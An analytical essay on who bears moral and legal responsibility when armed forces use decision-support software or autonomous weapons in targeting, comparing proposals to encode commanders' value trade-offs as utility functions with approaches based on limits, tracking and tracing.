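# Human responsibility for lethal decisions made with machine assistance

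## Machine-assisted killing and the meanings of responsibility

Armed forces use software at many points between the first report of a possible target and the attack. Some of it sorts intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve, and some controls weapons that find and strike targets without anyone approving the particular attack. Philosophers, lawyers and officers disagree about who is responsible for the resulting deaths, especially those caused by mistake.

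For years the argument was mostly about autonomous weapons, which states have debated in Geneva under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. It has since widened to include software that only advises. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, links the new attention to reports that such software has been used in Israel's operations in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

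### The steps of a strike

Armed forces differ in how they decide whether to bomb a building that analysts believe is an enemy headquarters. The procedure below comes from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting manual for operations in which several services fight under one commander. In practice, staffs carry out some steps at the same time and repeat others.

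The process starts before anyone has looked at the building, when the commander issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as adequate identification, which actions are allowed, and who may validate targets or approve the target list in the commander's place. Analysts who then come across the building nominate it as a target and open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information. When the folder meets the required standard, the building goes on a list of candidate targets.

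If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread what the building is for, intelligence agencies can vet it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say vetting serves to clarify the risk and uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A validation board then checks the building against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fight), and enters it on the target list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, religious sites and other protected places. They update it continuously, but it cannot flag a place that no one has added.

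Next, specialists choose a weapon and an aimpoint, and trained analysts estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis, from a first look at the target's surroundings to a casualty estimate that draws on tables of population density. Senior commanders must apply the method when they judge proportionality, the legal rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. But in their targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty figures alone. Where the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

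Legal review can occur throughout the sequence, since a military lawyer should be available at every level of command and commanders should consult the lawyer during both planning and execution. The lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision. The commander is normally given a list of many targets in a briefing, with a summary of the plan, and approves, rejects or changes the list. The staff then send orders to the units.

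The unit plans its mission, confirms that the building's location and function still match the folder, and attacks. With a satellite-guided bomb, the pilot may never see the target. If it becomes apparent that the building is no longer a lawful target, the force must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage.

All this describes a planned strike. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff compress the work, often into the current day, and a single aircraft may find, identify and attack the target with much less coordination and approval than usual. The general standards stay the same, but the people applying them may have less information in the target folder.

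Software can assist with almost any step of targeting. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed the automation of targeting as decision support, encouraged commanders to automate steps where possible, and warned of "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Blanchard and Bruun describe newer uses, some known only from press reports or a manufacturer's advertising. The table combines the two accounts.

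| Step | People who act | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Commander, planners | Run wargames; direct support for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration |
| Intelligence record and nomination | Analysts | Search databases, fill folders, flag people whose habits resemble those of suspects |
| Vetting, validation, listing | Intelligence agencies, validation board | Store the lists, rank targets |
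| Choice of weapon, estimate of civilian harm | Weapon specialists, certified analysts | Predict weapon effects, map nearby infrastructure, suggest a munition |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Supply information on which the lawyer relies |
| Approval | Commander or delegate; in sensitive cases the Secretary of Defense or the President | Compare courses of action |
| Launch and engagement | Crew or operator | Track the target, cue a weapon; in an autonomous weapon, select and strike |
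| Assessment | Analysts | Estimate the damage |

### Advice and autonomy

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain artificial intelligence, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by what the human decides. The user of an autonomous weapon makes a general decision beforehand, for example to attack a certain type of vehicle, and the weapon turns that into particular strikes. With decision support, a person still decides on each strike. If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, an attack therefore follows unless something stops it, whereas a wrong recommendation from a decision-support system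 kills only if someone acts on it. Another consequence, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021), is that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force.

Writers also classify systems by the human's place in a "loop". A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop can stop an attack but need not approve it, and a person *off* the loop can do neither once the weapon is released. These labels describe how a system is used better than they describe its hardware. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. If the crew can still intervene in auto-fire mode, switching to it from manual moves them from in the loop to on it.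 Similarly, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same type of software might control a weapon or only support a person's targeting decision.

Someone who is off the loop after launch may have been deeply involved in every earlier step, including writing the guidance or choosing the area of attack. It is also possible to be formally in the loop but do very little there. Blanchard and Bruun warn that operators who passively approve recommendations effectively turn decision support into an autonomous weapon. Both problems help explain why many people ask for "meaningful human control", meaning enough control for responsibility, and why they disagree about what it consists of.

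### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose a clerk at an artillery headquarters carelessly swaps two digits in a grid reference. A gunner fires at the coordinates he receives and kills a family. The battery's commander must ensure that a second person checks every reference. She had assigned this to a reliable sergeant, but he collapsed at his desk minutes before the order went out, and nobody had told her yet.

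The gunner is *causally responsible* for the family's deaths because he fired the shot, and so is the clerk, whose slip sent it there. *Moral responsibility* for a bad outcome means being an appropriate target of blame, and only the clerk seems to be one. Checking the coordinates was one of the commander's *duties of office*, whether or not she did anything wrong. She also faces *accountability*, which means having to explain an act to others and bear consequences for it, because she must tell an inquiry what happened and may lose her post. If the only criminal charge available requires intent, no court convicts anyone, and the state pays the family compensation. The state then carries *legal liability* for deaths that no one in its government helped cause.

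One person is often responsible in all five senses, as when an officer knowingly orders an unlawful attack. The law can also tie liability to a person's office, as in command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But being responsible in one sense doesn't guarantee being responsible in the others, and people arguing about machines in war often switch between senses.

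The claim that humans remain responsible whatever the machine does is a legal one in the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, which states that humans, not machines, are legally responsible for decisions to use force. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC adds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must determine whether the attacks are lawful and remain accountable for those determinations. Someone can accept both statements and still doubt that anybody deserves blame for a particular death, because assigning an officer a duty does not make her blameworthy for something she could neither foresee nor prevent.

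### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who excused some acts done under force or through ignorance.

*Control* means, roughly, that the outcome depended on her choice and that she could have chosen otherwise. It can be indirect. A man who lights a fire in a dry field cannot control where the wind takes it, but he did control whether to light it, so people still hold him responsible if the next farm burns down.

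*Knowledge* means that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what was likely to result. The man in the field did not know which farm would burn, so whether he meets this condition depends on how specific the knowledge must be. If it is enough to know the kind of harm and roughly how likely it is, the user of an autonomous weapon can meet the condition without knowing whom the weapon will hit. If blame for a death requires some awareness of that particular attack, the user will often fail to meet it. Much of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about which of these standards is right.

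Ignorance excuses when it is not the person's own fault. Go back to the suspected headquarters, and suppose that the enemy left a month ago and a clinic moved in. One officer approves the strike after examining recent images and reports, none of which gives any hint of the change. Her ignorance is excusable. Another skips the images because he wants to go to bed. He is equally ignorant of the clinic, but his ignorance is culpable, since he could have found out and ought to have tried. (Philosophers disagree about whether he is then to blame for the deaths or only for the carelessness that led to them.)

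The case is harder when an officer would have checked each target but has only a minute for each because someone above her set that pace. Much of the fault for her ignorance then seems to lie with whoever set it. Similarly, a user's fault for not understanding the software depends partly on whether she ignored the training on how it fails or never received any.

In a February 2026 essay for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Nicholas Carroll describes a case in which both conditions are hard to meet. A targeting system misidentifies a structure as a military installation and recommends a strike. An operator, short of time and trusting the system's high confidence score, authorises it. Carroll asks whether the fault lies with the operator, the developers who trained the system on flawed data, the commander who approved its deployment, or nobody.

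The operator had control, at least formally, since he could have refused, but he may not have known the system's limits. The developers were better placed to know about the data but had no say over this strike. The commander controlled whether the unit used the system at all and had a duty to ask how often it was wrong, though he may have known nothing about this building. So it is possible that each of them had some of the control and knowledge that blame requires, but none had enough. One of them may also simply have been negligent; Carroll's example leaves that open. Among other things, Carroll recommends that such systems log their decisions. Logs would help an inquiry establish who saw what and when, but would not give the operator the time he lacked.

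### The two questions

When a machine-assisted strike kills someone, the causal chain nearly always includes people, and responsibility can usually be assigned to an office-holder under the law. It is harder to establish whether anyone in the chain had the control and knowledge that moral responsibility requires, and whether that person will in fact have to answer for the death.

The other, narrower question is whether a commander who writes down her value trade-offs is as responsible for a strike that a machine picks using them, and for whoever dies in it, as if she had picked it herself. Her trade-offs state how much of one good, such as civilian lives, may be given up for another, such as destroying a target. The most exact form of this record is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that a machine can compare options. Suppose she gives 100 points to destroying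 a headquarters and subtracts 20 for each civilian death. A daytime strike with a 90 per cent chance of success and three expected civilian deaths scores 90 − 60 = 30. A night strike with a 70 per cent chance of success and one expected civilian death scores 70 − 20 = 50, so the machine picks the night strike.

Supporters of written trade-offs hold that whoever sets the weights has made the decision, because the weights are its moral substance. Others rely more on limits, with people deciding where, when and against what a system may operate and accepting responsibility in advance for what it does there. One version of this view includes a tracing condition, which requires the system to be designed so that its outcomes can be traced to at least one suitable person who designed or used it. Sceptics reply that some deaths will fall into a responsibility gap, where blame seems due but no person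 meets the conditions for it. A further group divides responsibility among commanders, developers and states, and thinks it a mistake to look for one person who bears all of it.

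## The case for writing down the commander's trade-offs

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, three US Air Force officers argue that the weights are the decision (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021). They accept that a force which surrenders life-and-death choices to algorithms gives up its standing as a moral actor. But they think the debate has wrongly treated a choice as a single thing that either a person or a machine must make. They break it into steps and ask who should do each one.

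### Four steps, divided between machine and commander

DeWees and colleagues give the example of a fighter pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system. She first lists her alternatives, attacking from long range, where she is safer, or from close in, where she is more likely to succeed. Then she defines the four results that matter, since she may or may not destroy the missile system and may or may not survive. Next she estimates how likely each result is under each alternative. Finally she puts a value on each result, using one scale for the mission, her own life, and the lives of enemy combatants and bystanders. DeWees and colleagues call this step the value trade-off.

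The rest is arithmetic. For each alternative, she multiplies the value of every result by its probability and adds up the products:

expected utility of an alternative = sum of (probability of each result, given that alternative × value of that result)

The rational choice is the alternative with the highest total. A machine has to calculate the totals, though pilots do not do this in the cockpit and DeWees and colleagues don't think pilots should.

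DeWees and colleagues would give the first three steps to machines. Real combat offers far more alternatives than the pilot's two, and software can search them and may find some the staff had not considered. People tend to judge probabilities by how easily examples come to mind rather than by how often something has happened, and most cannot correctly combine even two conditional probabilities. DeWees and colleagues still want people to supply some starting assumptions and to correct algorithms that have learned from unrepresentative data, but they expect these corrections to be small.

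The commander still has to make the trade-off because better information does not settle it. Even if she is certain that a mission will succeed and that the pilot will die, she can be torn over whether to order it. But DeWees and colleagues say she can build her control and responsibility into the utility function in advance, which would let subordinates, "and potentially even autonomous machines", act in her absence. So the proposal covers autonomous weapons as well as decision-support systems.

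In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without losses scores 1,000. Destroying two carriers and losing two jets also scores 1,000, so the machine would rank the two outcomes equally. If she strongly prefers the first, the points are wrong. Either losing a jet should subtract more than 500 points or the second carrier should count for less than the first, and she should adjust the numbers until the machine ranks the outcomes as she does. DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers help her by presenting realistic hypothetical choices.

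The same method puts a price on lives. DeWees and colleagues expect that commanders will have to record, for instance, that a pilot has a 12 per cent chance of dying on a mission and that the target is worth the risk. Commanders accept such risks already. Suppose the mission is certain to destroy the target. A commander who orders it when she could have called it off is treating the target as worth at least 0.12 of the pilot's life, or the life as worth at most about 8.3 such targets. She has accepted that limit whether or not anyone writes it down. This is perhaps the best argument for the proposal, since the alternative to written trade-offs is unwritten ones, which nobody can inspect. (Whether commanders have weights exact enough to write down is a separate dispute.)

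DeWees and colleagues conclude that if the trade-offs can be tied to a decision-maker, "ethical responsibility lies with that decision-maker".

### The argument as premises

They don't set the argument out formally, but a reconstruction might run:

1. To choose an attack is to list alternatives, define results, estimate probabilities and weigh values, and then to do the arithmetic.
2. Everything except weighing the values is a technical task, which a machine can do without making a moral judgement.
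3. So whoever weighs the values makes the moral judgement in the choice.
4. Whoever makes the moral judgement in a choice is morally responsible for that choice.
5. A commander can weigh the values before an attack, in a form that a machine then applies unchanged.
6. So a commander who does this is morally responsible for the attacks that the machine chooses.

Ordinary military practice gives some support to premise 4, which ties responsibility to the moral judgement. A commander who orders a bombardment is no less responsible for it when her staff work out the firing angles. In the American targeting procedure, she also relies on analysts and weapon specialists. If software replaced some of these people, her part in the decision would stay about the same.

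Writing down the trade-offs might enlarge the commander's role. A subordinate ordered to keep civilian harm low has to guess whether the commander would accept four deaths for a better chance of destroying a headquarters. If the commander has specified how much weight to give civilian deaths against military gain, the subordinate doesn't have to guess. DeWees and colleagues claim that a formal model reflects a leader's values better than the most carefully written rules of engagement.

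Premise 2, that the other steps are merely technical, is harder to defend. DeWees and colleagues call those steps "complicated but unobjectionable", yet they also want developers to show that the machine's lists and estimates do not favour "wanton destruction". Asking for this would be pointless if the technical steps could not go morally wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose again that a headquarters is worth 100 points. If the force strikes now, it has a 0.9 chance of success and should expect to kill 4 civilians. If it waits until night, the chance of success falls to 0.6 and the expected deaths to 0.5. Let *w* be the number of points that the commander subtracts for each civilian death. Then:

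strike now = 0.9 × 100 − 4*w* = 90 − 4*w*

wait = 0.6 × 100 − 0.5*w* = 60 − 0.5*w*

Striking now adds 30 points of expected military value and 3.5 expected deaths. The machine therefore strikes now if *w* is below 30/3.5, or about 8.6.

| Points per death (*w*) | Expected deaths if the force strikes now | Score for striking now | Score for waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 70 | 57.5 | Strike now |
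| 10 | 4 | 50 | 55 | Wait |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | 57.5 | Wait |

The proposal is most persuasive in the first two rows. Two commanders face the same facts but get different strikes, only because they wrote down different weights. If all cases were like this, it would be hard to deny that the commander who sets the weight makes the decision.

But the result also depends on the steps the machine performs. Suppose the software fails to list waiting until night as an option and compares an immediate strike only with not attacking, which scores 0. It then strikes immediately at any weight below 22.5. A commander who set the weight at 10 gets the immediate strike, although a complete list would have led to the night attack. The software may also leave out a type of result, such as deaths from disease after a strike breaks a water main. Those deaths then have no effect on the decision, however high she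 set the weight.

The third row of the table is about a false estimate. The commander set the weight at 5, and the software expected 4 deaths, so the force struck. In fact the evidence, properly analysed, supported an expectation of 12, because several families had moved into the upper floors. With the correct figure, the same weight favoured waiting, by 57.5 to 30. (Smaller errors would have made no difference. At this weight, striking now stays ahead until the expected deaths reach 6.5.)

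Who is responsible for that error? The commander's values were not at fault, because the weight she set would have ruled out this strike given the true facts. An inquiry that traced the strike back to her trade-offs would find good evidence that she would not have wanted it.

DeWees and colleagues do not discuss such a case, but their essay contains most of a reply. They say that "rational" does not mean "successful" and that good decisions will sometimes have bad outcomes. That would be enough if it had been right to expect 4 deaths and 12 people had happened to die, but here the estimate was wrong before anyone fired.

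They could add that someone has to make the estimate, and that a human analyst would probably get it wrong more often. They also give developers a duty to show that the estimates are not biased. The developers are to blame for a false estimate if they skipped the tests, and the commander is to blame if she used the software in a crowded district despite their warning that it undercounts people there. If everyone took due care, it is an honest mistake of the kind commanders have always made when they relied on careful intelligence officers who were wrong. She is still responsible for ordering a strike based on the best estimate available, but she isn't to blame for the estimate being false.

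I think most people would judge a human analyst's mistake in the same way, so the reply is a reasonable one.

The written weights make the commander responsible for a policy on how many expected deaths she will accept for a given military gain. Whether she is also to blame for particular deaths under that policy depends on what she knew, or should have known, about the software.

The claim that machines estimate better also needs some qualification. Past frequencies help only where there is a record of similar cases, and an enemy trying to deceive sensors can make an old record misleading. DeWees and colleagues themselves say that computer science has a long way to go before it can do what they assume. People other than the developer and the commander could also introduce errors. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht point to integrators, a group between developers and users. An integrator might,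 for example, connect sound software to an outdated population table.

### TNO's goal function

Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does work for the Ministry of Defence, had published a more elaborate scheme in the journal Militaire Spectator in 2019. They proposed to govern military systems with a "goal function", their term for a utility function, which combines several goals and gives each a weight. Their civilian example is a self-driving car that balances travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety.

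They prefer this to a list of rules because nobody can write a rule for every situation, and someone still has to make a trade-off when two rules conflict. They would still let armed forces hard-code some rules of engagement as red lines, although the system might then have to reject the highest-scoring option.

DeWees and colleagues leave the weights to the commander. Elands and colleagues divide them among three levels:

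- The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war, preferably for all military operations.
- For a particular mission, the government and the military authorities set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement.
- The commander then writes the mission goal function, which must comply with everything set above her.

The argument is that soldiers now have to interpret general rules under time pressure, often with some discomfort, when the legislature should make these judgements. If no ethical goal function exists yet, a commander short of time may write the ethical part herself, and the legislature can evaluate it.

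A commander can get around the legislature's weight per death by changing the value she assigns to the target, because only the ratio between the two affects the choice in the headquarters example. Suppose the legislature fixes the weight at 10, so that the machine waits. If the commander wants the immediate strike, she can raise the value of the headquarters from 100 to 200, and striking now then scores 140 against 115 for waiting. To prevent this, legislators would have to fix the scale for targets as well, or at least cap the value that a commander may assign. The requirement that her function comply with theirs could include such a cap, but Elands and colleagues don't discuss this.

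They also leave open who chooses whether the system goes by the average result or the worst possible one. An engineer who picked the rule would be making a moral choice, even without changing the weights, because the rule can determine whether the system strikes. Suppose the estimate of 4 deaths combines an 80 per cent chance of 2 deaths with a 20 per cent chance of 12, while waiting carries a 25 per cent chance of 2 deaths and otherwise none. With a weight of 5, a system that goes by averages strikes now, as before. A system that goes by the worst case compares the worst result of striking now, a failed strike that kills 12 people (−60), with the worst result of waiting, a failed strike that kills 2 (−10), and it waits.

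Before the mission, the commander can ask how the system would act in hypothetical situations. The system then selects a plan and explains it, and she approves or vetoes it. While the system carries out the plan, she or an operator can abort if the system malfunctions, performs far below expectations or departs from the goal function. But anyone who overrides a plan that the system derived from the goal function is accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and may have to justify doing so to judicial authorities.

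An officer might suspect that the software has missed two-thirds of the civilians near the headquarters. If she can show this, rejecting the plan presumably counts as stopping a faulty system, which the framework allows. If she only has a hunch, she may have to justify overriding the function, but she would face no comparable demand if she approved the plan. The rule stops commanders from ignoring the legislature's values, but it could also discourage them from questioning a false estimate.

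Elands and colleagues make the manufacturer responsible for testing the system before deployment, against the ethical goal function and various missions and scenarios that the military authorities provide. A court then decides who is accountable for any unlawful act, using evidence from the commander, the manufacturer and the system. Under this scheme, the manufacturer would probably be accountable for the false estimate if the software failed tests that included crowded buildings. If the authorities never supplied such a scenario, they would seem to be partly at fault.

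The framework appeals mainly by comparison with current practice. Armed forces already use software to estimate civilian harm, and the software's designers have decided which information matters and which to ignore as noise. Elands and colleagues doubt that any single person can understand every contribution to a modern operation. If a state published its ethical goal function, courts, allies and campaign groups could at least examine the values in it. But Elands and colleagues said in 2019 that research had yet to validate the advantages they claimed.

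### Revising the function

The 2019 scheme already required the legislature to update the ethical goals as society and technology changed. In later work, TNO made revision central to the proposal and shared the job of setting values more widely.

In *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023) give much of this work to a team of lawyers, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers, developers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide. The team assesses the risk of unintended harm from a particular system in a particular setting and defines the goals and values. It then decides whether the system needs a "harm model", which approximately represents those goals and values. Simple rules may be enough for a fairly predictable weapon, such as the Goalkeeper gun that defends Dutch warships at close range. If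 an attack would be too fast for human approval, the team may choose "human-before-the-loop" control, in which people specify the values beforehand and the system acts on them.

Some formal body, probably the government, would choose the team, but no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should. The team's members may also disagree. Werkhoven, TNO's chief scientist, told Computer Weekly that people agree more on values in medicine than in other domains. The values could also come from the public. For *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, researchers consulted 1,980 Australians about the values that matter for an autonomous minesweeping submarine and a drone that can drop bombs.

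A scenario in the 2023 paper shows a commander reaching a choice that a written function does not cover. Armed drones are approaching a United Nations compound while refugees walk towards it. Using live images from her own drone, the commander shoots down only the drones that are not above the refugees. When she loses the images, she switches the defences to fully automatic, because they can still receive the drone's data. They are less accurate than a skilled operator, but they are designed not to attack drones above people. Then she learns that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and she has to consider sending her drone there, which would mean no longer countering the drone attack.

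Elands and colleagues say that the operator must take over if the function and the system's model of the world do not cover a situation. That is sensible, but it returns the decision to a commander who switched the system to automatic because she could no longer see what was happening. It also works only if somebody notices in time that the situation has changed.

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes the life cycle of military AI as four connected loops. Governance sets laws and principles. Design turns them into requirements and assigns responsibilities. Development builds and tests the system and trains its users. Operation covers configuring the system for a mission and the mission itself. Each loop constrains the ones inside it, and experience from the inner loops informs the outer ones.

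They illustrate this with remotely activated guns that protect a base from car bombs. Once a guard gives the order, the guns fire automatically within a set zone, where bystanders or base personnel may be present. Officials review the weapon before use, designers specify the controls and what the guns do when something fails, and guards train to use the guns. After the guns enter service, staff monitor incidents, and this monitoring may lead to new training, a new design or even changed ethical principles.

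This version keeps the ethical goal function as one of fifteen methods and functions, alongside measures such as banning a system from cities or putting a fence around it. In 2019 each office was responsible for its own part of the function, but responsibilities now depend on which methods people select. Those who develop a method must communicate its strengths and limits, and those who choose to apply it are accountable for the results in their setting. In the headquarters strike, whoever chose to use the software there would be largely responsible for the false estimate, unless its developers had failed to disclose a known weakness.

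Written weights should make revision easier, because reviewers can distinguish a bad estimate from a bad weight. If strikes with an average estimate of 4 deaths kill 12 people on average, the estimates need fixing. If they kill about 4 and the public is appalled, the weight given to those deaths is too low. A single strike that kills 12 is not enough to show whether the estimate was wrong, the weight was wrong, or the result was just bad luck.

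To learn from its strikes, a force also has to know how many people it killed. INSS's *Losing the Loop* warns that information about effects on the ground may pass through the same data systems that informed the decision to strike, so that the force infers outcomes rather than observing them. Software that missed families before the strike might then miss them again in the damage assessment, and nobody would correct the estimate.

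### Testing values set in advance

TNO has also run an experiment in which people gave a machine their values and let it decide, though in a medical setting. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor in a simulated pandemic and allocate three intensive-care beds and six ward beds among 16 patients. The participants first did this alone, then answered questions about whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority. The software turned each person's answers into a personal algorithm.

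Each participant then worked with a software agent in three ways, in random order. In one, the agent gave advice and the participant decided. In another, the participant and the agent divided the patients between them. In the third, the agent applied the medical guidelines and the participant's stated values to all the patients on its own. This third way is the closest to what DeWees and colleagues propose.

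Participants felt more engaged, had more control and complied better with the ethical guidelines when they received advice or shared the work. When the agent decided alone, they reported feeling less burdened by moral considerations. In 2019 Elands and colleagues had listed relief from moral pressure as an advantage of a goal function. In this trial, that relief came with a loss of control, which is a problem if the person who set the values is to remain fully responsible.

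The trial is weak evidence about commanders. It was small, and its main purpose was to test ways of measuring control. Van den Bosch and colleagues ran it in February 2021, when software was much less capable. It also used a few questions about social factors, which capture far less than a carefully built utility function would, and such a function might have left participants with more control. Still, a larger experiment had a similar result. For *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, 72 people worked in simulated firefighting with agents that allocated decisions to themselves or to the human. Moral trust, agreement with the agent and meaningful human control were all higher when the agent had less autonomy.

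## The case for setting limits and accepting responsibility in advance

Before an attack, a commander can limit what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. She can also agree to answer for whatever it does. Neither requires her to put a number on anyone's life. Armed forces are used to setting such limits, since every minefield and every missile that guides itself after launch depends on someone carefully choosing the place and time. It is difficult to say what connection between her earlier act and a later death is enough to make her responsible for it.

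### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, looked for that connection in the philosophy of free will. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help an injured stranger does not meet the first condition, because fear keeps him indoors even though he sees that he ought to go. Someone acting under brainwashing does not meet the second. But a person can own a very crude process. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she is still responsible for the result because she chose to rely on chance.

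Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and the people around it as a single process. They derive two conditions from this that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The test, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system's response would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose the software reports no children at a target. It tracks that fact only if it would have reported children had there been any. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A targeting system with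 a similar flaw could pass many tests, yet its output would not change when the commander's reason for attacking had disappeared.

The reasons a system tracks can belong to its designers or to legislators instead of its operator, and they can be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, which is why she is clearly culpable.

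The *tracing condition* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead. Similarly, a commander may have no control over a weapon at the moment of impact and still be responsible because of what she understood when she launched it.

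Users therefore have a duty to check a system before they use it. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot must find out before take-off whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, his responsibility for a collision traces back to that failure. But no pilot can inspect everything himself, so designers have a duty to make such checks feasible.

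The tracing condition is hard to meet because one person must have both kinds of understanding. The lawyer Mark Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedures were already enough, since a commander who follows them will use autonomous weapons only where they behave as intended, and one who ignores them is plainly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a commander given this task may not be able to perform it. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

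Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how the condition can fail even when nobody means any harm. The programmers know the machine's weaknesses but consider its use the commander's responsibility. The commander agrees, but she overestimates the machine because she was poorly trained. They call this a responsibility gap. The families in the headquarters example could die this way if the developers knew that their software undercounts people in crowded districts and the commander did not.

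The proposed remedies are training, clear duties and better design of machines and their surroundings. For example, if a self-driving car cannot safely share a road with cyclists, engineers can give it a separate lane.

### Limits on target, place and time

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, applies much the same idea to weapons that are off the loop. He is responding to campaign groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, which have demanded human control over each attack. Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise. It would rule out automatic missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades. It might even rule out munitions that scatter smaller warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads disperse.

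Wood's main example is a thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it then switches the heating and cooling without him, but he still controls the temperature. In a harder version, a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat is now a smart one that has learned to keep the room at what *feels* like 72°F to Wood, so it lowers the temperature because he is wearing a thick sweater. He can change the setting only early in the morning, and he forgot to. According to Wood, he controlled the thermostat throughout and is at fault for forgetting his visitor.

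Wood thinks the tracking condition asks too much. No weapon responds to moral reasons, and international law does not require one to. A man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, even though he uses it recklessly and does not control where the bullets land. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

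Some of the limits Wood has in mind are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Others apply to the operation. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration, and cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its user can keep it away from farmland, or release it at night, when tanks may be in the field but farmers are not. She can also set the targeting parameters, such as how closely an object must match the profile, which sensors must detect a match, and which markings rule out an attack. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she may need to switch off the seismic sensor, because otherwise the weapon will never find a match.

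In a hypothetical example, the weapon attacks every vehicle in a grid square that contains 12 tanks and, by day, 6 farm vehicles. A third of its daytime targets are civilian. If one farm vehicle is out on one night in ten, and none on the others, releasing the weapon at night reduces the expected number of civilian targets from 6 to 0.1, or less than 1 per cent of all targets. This improvement comes entirely from the commander's knowledge of farmers' hours, with no change to the software, and it disappears if farmers work through the night during harvest.

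Wood accepts that a well-limited weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target. He compares its user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing civilians may be inside. The soldier controls the grenade, though he does not control everything that follows. But Wood requires the user to be competent enough to foresee, within reason, what the weapon will do. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and he assumes throughout that armed forces are trying to obey the law.

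The thermostat example shows that a person can control a device that cannot take his reasons into account, but not that he is to blame for everything it does. Wood is at fault because he knew his colleague was coming. If the colleague had dropped in unannounced, Wood would have had the same control over the thermostat, but nobody would blame him. Refugees who walk into the grid square after launch are like the unannounced visitor. The commander controlled the weapon that killed them, but whether she is to blame depends on whether she ought to have expected them.

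A time limit reduces the number of people the weapon can reach, and it also makes ignorance harder to plead. A commander who releases a weapon for twenty minutes can find out a good deal about who will be in the area. She knows she cannot do this if she releases it for a week, so people can blame her for choosing to release it for that long.

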